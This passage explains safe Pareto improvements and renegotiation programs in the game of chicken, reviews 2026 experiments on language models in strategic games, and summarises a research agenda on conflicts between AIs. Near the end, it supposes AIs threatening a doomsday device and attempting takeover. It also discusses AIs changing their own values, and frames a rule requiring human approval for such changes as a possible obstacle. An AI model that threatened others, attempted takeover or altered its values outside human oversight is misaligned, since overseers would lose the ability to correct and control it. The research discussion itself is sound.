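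Other experiments from 2026 do include chicken, but the players can't read each other's code. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including chicken and a version with higher stakes. The models' cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Their attitudes to risk varied much less, and 20 of the 25 scored very low on an index of risk-taking.

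In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) come closest to the designers' problem. They treat the choice of a language model as a move in a higher-level game, since "choosing a model is choosing a strategy". They had ten models play five games, including chicken, with 300 single-round matches for each pairing.

In chicken, Granite4.1 8B dared in 96% of rounds, while a smaller and a larger model from the same family never dared. The 8B model scored 69.6 out of 100, the lowest of the ten models, and the two that never dared had the highest scores, 87.5 and 87.3. Swerving was the better choice because enough of the other models dared.

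These scores depend on the mix of opponents, as in the population calculations. If every designer saw the scores and chose a model that never dares, a model that always dares would become the best choice. Mammadli and colleagues also tested methods that learn from results which model to use. The most reliable was a simple method that tried different models and increasingly favoured those that had done well, but across the games it did worse than always using the best single model.

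## Programs that renegotiate instead of crashing

Two DareBots crash even though both designers would prefer any other outcome in the table. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study what they call renegotiation programs, which first work out how they would ordinarily play and, if the result is bad for both, try to agree on something better.

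### How renegotiation works

The designer of a renegotiation program chooses a default program and a proposal for what should replace a crash. The default can be any ordinary program, such as DareBot or a responder. The replacement must be a Pareto improvement, meaning it is at least as good for both players and better for at least one.

```
Renegotiator(their_code):
    if their_code is not a Renegotiator:
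        output default(their_code)

    outcome = the moves that my default and their default
              make against each other
    if my_proposal(outcome) = their_proposal(outcome):
        output my move in that proposal
    otherwise:
        output my move in outcome
```

Suppose both designers use DareBot as the default and propose that both programs swerve instead of crashing:

1. Each program recognises the other as a Renegotiator.
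2. Each runs the two defaults against each other. Both dare, so the outcome would be a crash.
3. Each compares the proposals and finds that they match.
4. Both programs swerve, and their designers get 0 each instead of -10.

If one program's default is to dare and the other's is to swerve, any replacement that is better for one designer is worse for the other, so the programs play their defaults.

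Two Renegotiators can have different defaults, unlike two CliqueBots, which need identical source code. They only have to recognise each other's structure and make the same proposal. The calculation in step 2 ends because a default can't be a Renegotiator and the rules allow only programs that stop against each other.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the underlying idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). In their setting, players send representatives to play a game for them, without knowing how the representatives will play or even how likely each way of playing is. The players can jointly tell the representatives to consider only some of the moves, or to value the outcomes differently. New instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if they guarantee every player at least as high a payoff as the original instructions, however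 the representatives play.

For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each country the same chance of getting the territory as it would have of winning the war.

DiGiovanni and colleagues apply the definition of a safe Pareto improvement to programs. A change to both programs qualifies if neither designer gets less than before, whatever the original programs were, and at least one designer gets more for some pair of original programs. Adding the same renegotiation clause to both programs meets this definition. In chicken, a clause that replaces crashes with mutual swerving turns every -10 into 0 and leaves the other outcomes unchanged.

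This guarantee assumes that both programs change. If only one designer adds the clause, that designer can't be sure of the same benefit. The table shows a designer's payoff from submitting DareBot with and without a clause that proposes mutual swerving.

| Opponent | Plain DareBot | DareBot with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| DareBot with the same clause | -10 | 0 |
| DareBot with a clause that makes a different proposal | -10 | -10 |
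| SwerveBot | +1 | +1 |
| Responder that predicts correctly | +1 | +1 |
| Plain DareBot | -10 | -10 |
| Program that swerves only against DareBot's exact text | +1 | -10 |

The clause helps in the first row and makes no difference in the next four. In the last row it lowers the score by 11 points, because the opponent no longer finds the text it searches for.

DiGiovanni and colleagues rule out opponents like the last one by assuming that designers are certain nobody will punish renegotiation. A program that doesn't renegotiate with an opponent then treats it just as it would treat the opponent's default. They think it implausible that a program would respond differently to two opponents that behave identically towards it. Under this assumption, a designer can add a renegotiation clause to any program without expecting to lose by it.

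### Agreeing on a replacement

Programs can also crash because their proposals don't match, as the second row of the table shows. If the row player's program proposes that only the row player dare, and the column player's program proposes the reverse, the programs crash, even though either proposal would be better for both designers. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem for safe Pareto improvements. It closely resembles the original game of chicken.

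DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce the problem by letting each program accept a set of replacements instead of just one. If the two sets overlap, both programs use the same rule to pick an outcome from the overlap, chosen so that no other outcome there is better for both players.

Suppose each player's program accepts any replacement that gives the other player at most -0.5. The best outcome they can agree on is -0.5 each. No cell of the payoff table contains this outcome, but the programs can produce it with a lottery in which both dare 5% of the time and both swerve otherwise. The designers lose something by being stubborn, but much less than they would in a certain crash.

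The programs also have to use the same selection rule. If each program's rule picked the outcome in which only its own player dares, both programs would dare. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that designers have no reason to disagree about the rule, because they can get the same outcomes under any rule by adjusting the sets they accept. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare the choice to agreeing on a programming language.

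### No worse than conceding

Their main result is a lower bound on the players' payoffs. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome is a Pareto improvement on it. Following the economist Matthew Rabin, DiGiovanni and colleagues use the term "Pareto meet minimum" for the pair made up of each player's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. They prove that, under their assumptions, designers can always choose programs that guarantee at least these payoffs and that the designers like at least as much as any alternative.

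In chicken, every outcome without a crash is efficient, and a player does worst among these by swerving while the other dares. Each designer therefore gets at least -1, the same as from conceding to DareBot. This bound limits crashes to 10% of games, as in the folk theorem.

Suppose both defaults dare and the two sets of acceptable replacements don't overlap, so the programs would crash. The floor then comes about as follows:

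1. The row designer adds every replacement that gives the column player exactly -1 and the row player at least -1. If the column player's program accepts none of them, nothing changes. If it accepts one, the row designer gets at least -1 instead of -10.
2. The column designer adds every replacement that gives the row player exactly -1 and the column player at least -1, for the same reason.
3. Both sets now contain the outcome in which each player gets -1, so the programs can agree on at least that.

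If the programs would already agree on an outcome, any outcomes they add must not displace it. Suppose they would settle on 0 for the row player and -1.5 for the column player. If the row player's program also accepted -1 for each player, the selection rule might pick that outcome, and the row player's designer would lose a point. Programs therefore read each other's sets of accepted outcomes before adding to their own. In this example, the row player's program would add only outcomes that give the row player at least 0.

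The argument stops at -1 and doesn't extend to the more generous policy of also accepting mutual swerving. The column player's program might have been willing to let the row player win, since -1 is much better than -10. But if the row player's program accepts 0, the column player's designer has a reason to hold out for that instead.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that no higher floor is possible in general. Suppose each designer believes the other's program will probably accept barely more than -1. Each then offers only that, hoping to get almost +1. If both offer at most -0.99, the programs crash 9.9% of the time. Adding more rounds of renegotiation doesn't solve this, even if every round makes both designers better off.

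SwerveBot already guarantees -1 against every opponent. Renegotiation lets a designer try for +1 and still get at least -1 if the other program also dares and renegotiates.

The floor is more useful in games where conceding does little harm compared with conflict. Macé and colleagues' *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes two countries dividing a territory worth 100, where a war would do damage worth 50 to each. With renegotiation, each country gets at least 0, its payoff from handing over the whole territory.

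### What the argument assumes

The proof needs several assumptions about designers and programs:

| Assumption | Where the argument uses it |
|---|---|
| The designers choose at the same time, and neither choice influences the other | To compare two programs against the same set of possible opponents |
| Programs can recognise renegotiators, read their defaults and work out which outcomes they would accept from other programs | To calculate the default outcome and decide what to add |
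| Both designers know all the payoffs | To find the floor |
| Programs can use lotteries | To produce payoffs that aren't in the table, such as -1 each |
| Opponents that don't renegotiate treat a renegotiator like its default | To show that adding the clause costs nothing |
| Opponents don't accept less because a designer has added outcomes to a set | Steps 1 and 2 |
| If the designers add only outcomes that are at least as good for both as the one already selected, the selection rule makes neither worse off | To show that the additions don't displace a better agreement |
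| A designer who is indifferent accepts more outcomes rather than fewer | To show that both designers actually make the additions |

The sixth assumption has proved the most doubtful. DiGiovanni and colleagues defended it by arguing that an opponent gains nothing by accepting less in response to the additions. Lukas Finnveden objected that the program offers its fallback to any opponent that uses the same kind of renegotiation, however aggressively that opponent behaves.

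In chicken, suppose the column designer expects the row player's program to be certain to accept mutual swerving and to let the column player win with probability r. Mutual swerving gives the column player 0. If failing to win means a crash, holding out for a win gives an expected payoff of r - 10(1 - r), which is above 0 only if r is above 10/11, or about 91%. If failing means the fallback of -1 each, holding out gives r - (1 - r), which is above 0 whenever r is above 50%. So when r is between 50% and about 91%, the fallback gives the column designer a reason to hold out instead of accepting mutual swerving.

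*Update for readers*, a revised version of the summary by Macé and colleagues, calls the original argument "pretty questionable" and sketches a repair in which a program would add the fallback only if its opponent doesn't accept less in response. The writer thinks this is promising but isn't very confident that it works. The summary originally described the assumptions about beliefs as mild, but since July 2026 it has called them "arguably strong".

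### A softer crash makes daring cheaper

Designers who expect renegotiation may choose more aggressive defaults, even if renegotiation works perfectly once the programs meet. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

Suppose that in chicken, renegotiation replaces a crash with mutual swerving but fails with probability u, for reasons the designers can't influence. When both defaults dare, each designer's expected payoff is -10u, so choosing a default is a game of chicken with a milder crash. If u is above 0.1, each default dares with probability 1/(10u) in the mixed equilibrium. If u is 0.1 or less, daring is at least as good as swerving whatever the opponent does, so both defaults always dare.

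| Renegotiation fails | Each default dares | Programs crash | Payoff to each designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | 10% | 1% | -0.1 |
| 50% | 20% | 2% | -0.2 |
| 20% | 50% | 5% | -0.5 |
| 10% | always | 10% | -1 |
| 5% | always | 5% | -0.5 |
| 1% | always | 1% | -0.1 |
| never | always | never | 0 |

Renegotiation that works half the time doubles the crash rate. The designers benefit from renegotiation only if it works more than 99% of the time. A reliable fallback of -1 each affects their choices in the same way as the 10% row. Daring is then never worse than swerving, so both defaults dare and both designers get -1 instead of -0.1.

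These figures assume that designers play the mixed equilibrium. Designers who would have submitted two DareBots anyway gain from any chance of renegotiation.

A designer who foresees more aggressive defaults may refuse to renegotiate with programs that have them. DiGiovanni describes two conditions that such a designer might impose:

- **Participation independence:** a player's demands are the same as if the other player hadn't taken part in the renegotiation.
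- **Foreknowledge independence:** a player's demands are the same as if the player had known in advance that the other wouldn't take part.

Suppose a program's default is to dare 20% of the time, whether or not its opponent renegotiates. This default meets the first condition, but it fails the second if the program's designer would have chosen 10% after learning that the opponent wouldn't renegotiate.

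The 2024 result needs only the first condition, which holds automatically in that setting because the designers choose independently and the clause leaves each default unchanged. DiGiovanni finds the case for the second less clear, though some researchers consider it important. The second condition would at least ensure that preparing to renegotiate doesn't cause more crashes with opponents that won't do so.

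### Opponents that don't renegotiate

A plain DareBot has no renegotiation clause, so a Renegotiator runs its default program against it. If the default is DareBot, they crash. If the default is a responder, the Renegotiator swerves and gets -1, which again gives the other designer a reason to submit DareBot.

Suppose every opponent is either a plain DareBot or a DareBot with a matching clause. A DareBot with the clause then does better than SwerveBot only when plain DareBots make up less than 10% of opponents, the same limit as for CliqueBot.

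The 2024 argument implies that DareBot's designer has no reason to leave the clause out. But the designer might never have thought of it, or might have committed to DareBot before anyone proposed it. The designer might also expect an opponent to yield to a plain DareBot but not to one that renegotiates.

### The 2026 research agenda

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, published in April 2026, applies safe Pareto improvements to conflicts between AIs. DiGiovanni gives the example of two AIs negotiating over which values to build into a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation clauses, both keep their demands, but when these are incompatible, each tries to take over without using the device, so the conflict still happens but is less destructive.

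The agenda also covers surrogate goals. An agent builds a successor that cares slightly more about a new goal than about the agent's original one, and that is as willing to give in to threats as the agent was. Anyone making a threat then does better to target the new goal, and carrying out such a threat doesn't damage what the agent originally valued.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that people or early AIs will rule them out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal.

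Agents might also have the ability to use safe Pareto improvements but no incentive to. The agenda identifies three risks:

1. The other side takes part, but bargains harder because the first side is willing to renegotiate.
2. The other side refuses to take part and bargains harder.
3. The two sides insist on different improvements.

The Renegotiator in the pseudocode addresses the first risk by having the defaults read only each other, so an opponent's default can't see the clause and respond to it. The second risk remains, because an opponent that doesn't renegotiate reads the whole program. DiGiovanni suggests that such an opponent may bargain harder against anyone who uses safe Pareto improvements, without looking at the details, in case a closer reading would let others exploit it.

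The Center's agenda includes relaxing or testing three assumptions behind the 2024 result. Unpublished work suggests that the designers may not have to commit simultaneously, but the Center still has to check this. It also plans to study how far the result depends on beliefs about punishment, and whether agents need to verify exactly how others would have responded to different commitments. A surrogate goal might be easier to verify, since the other side would only have to check that the agent's goals had changed.

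Besides this theoretical work, the Center plans to test whether current AI models recommend commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, and to persuade AI companies to avoid ruling them out where that takes little effort. It also wants to prepare for AI systems to do more of the research, though it has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, a later post adds that refusing to renegotiate may signal aggressiveness, which is another reason to refuse. Another post criticises the assumption that bargainers play an equilibrium and recommends studying what they might reasonably believe about each other.

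Timing is also unresolved. Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, an agent with nothing at stake in the threats will already have set the demands. Agents may therefore need to commit to safe Pareto improvements early, but the pressure to commit early also drives commitment races.
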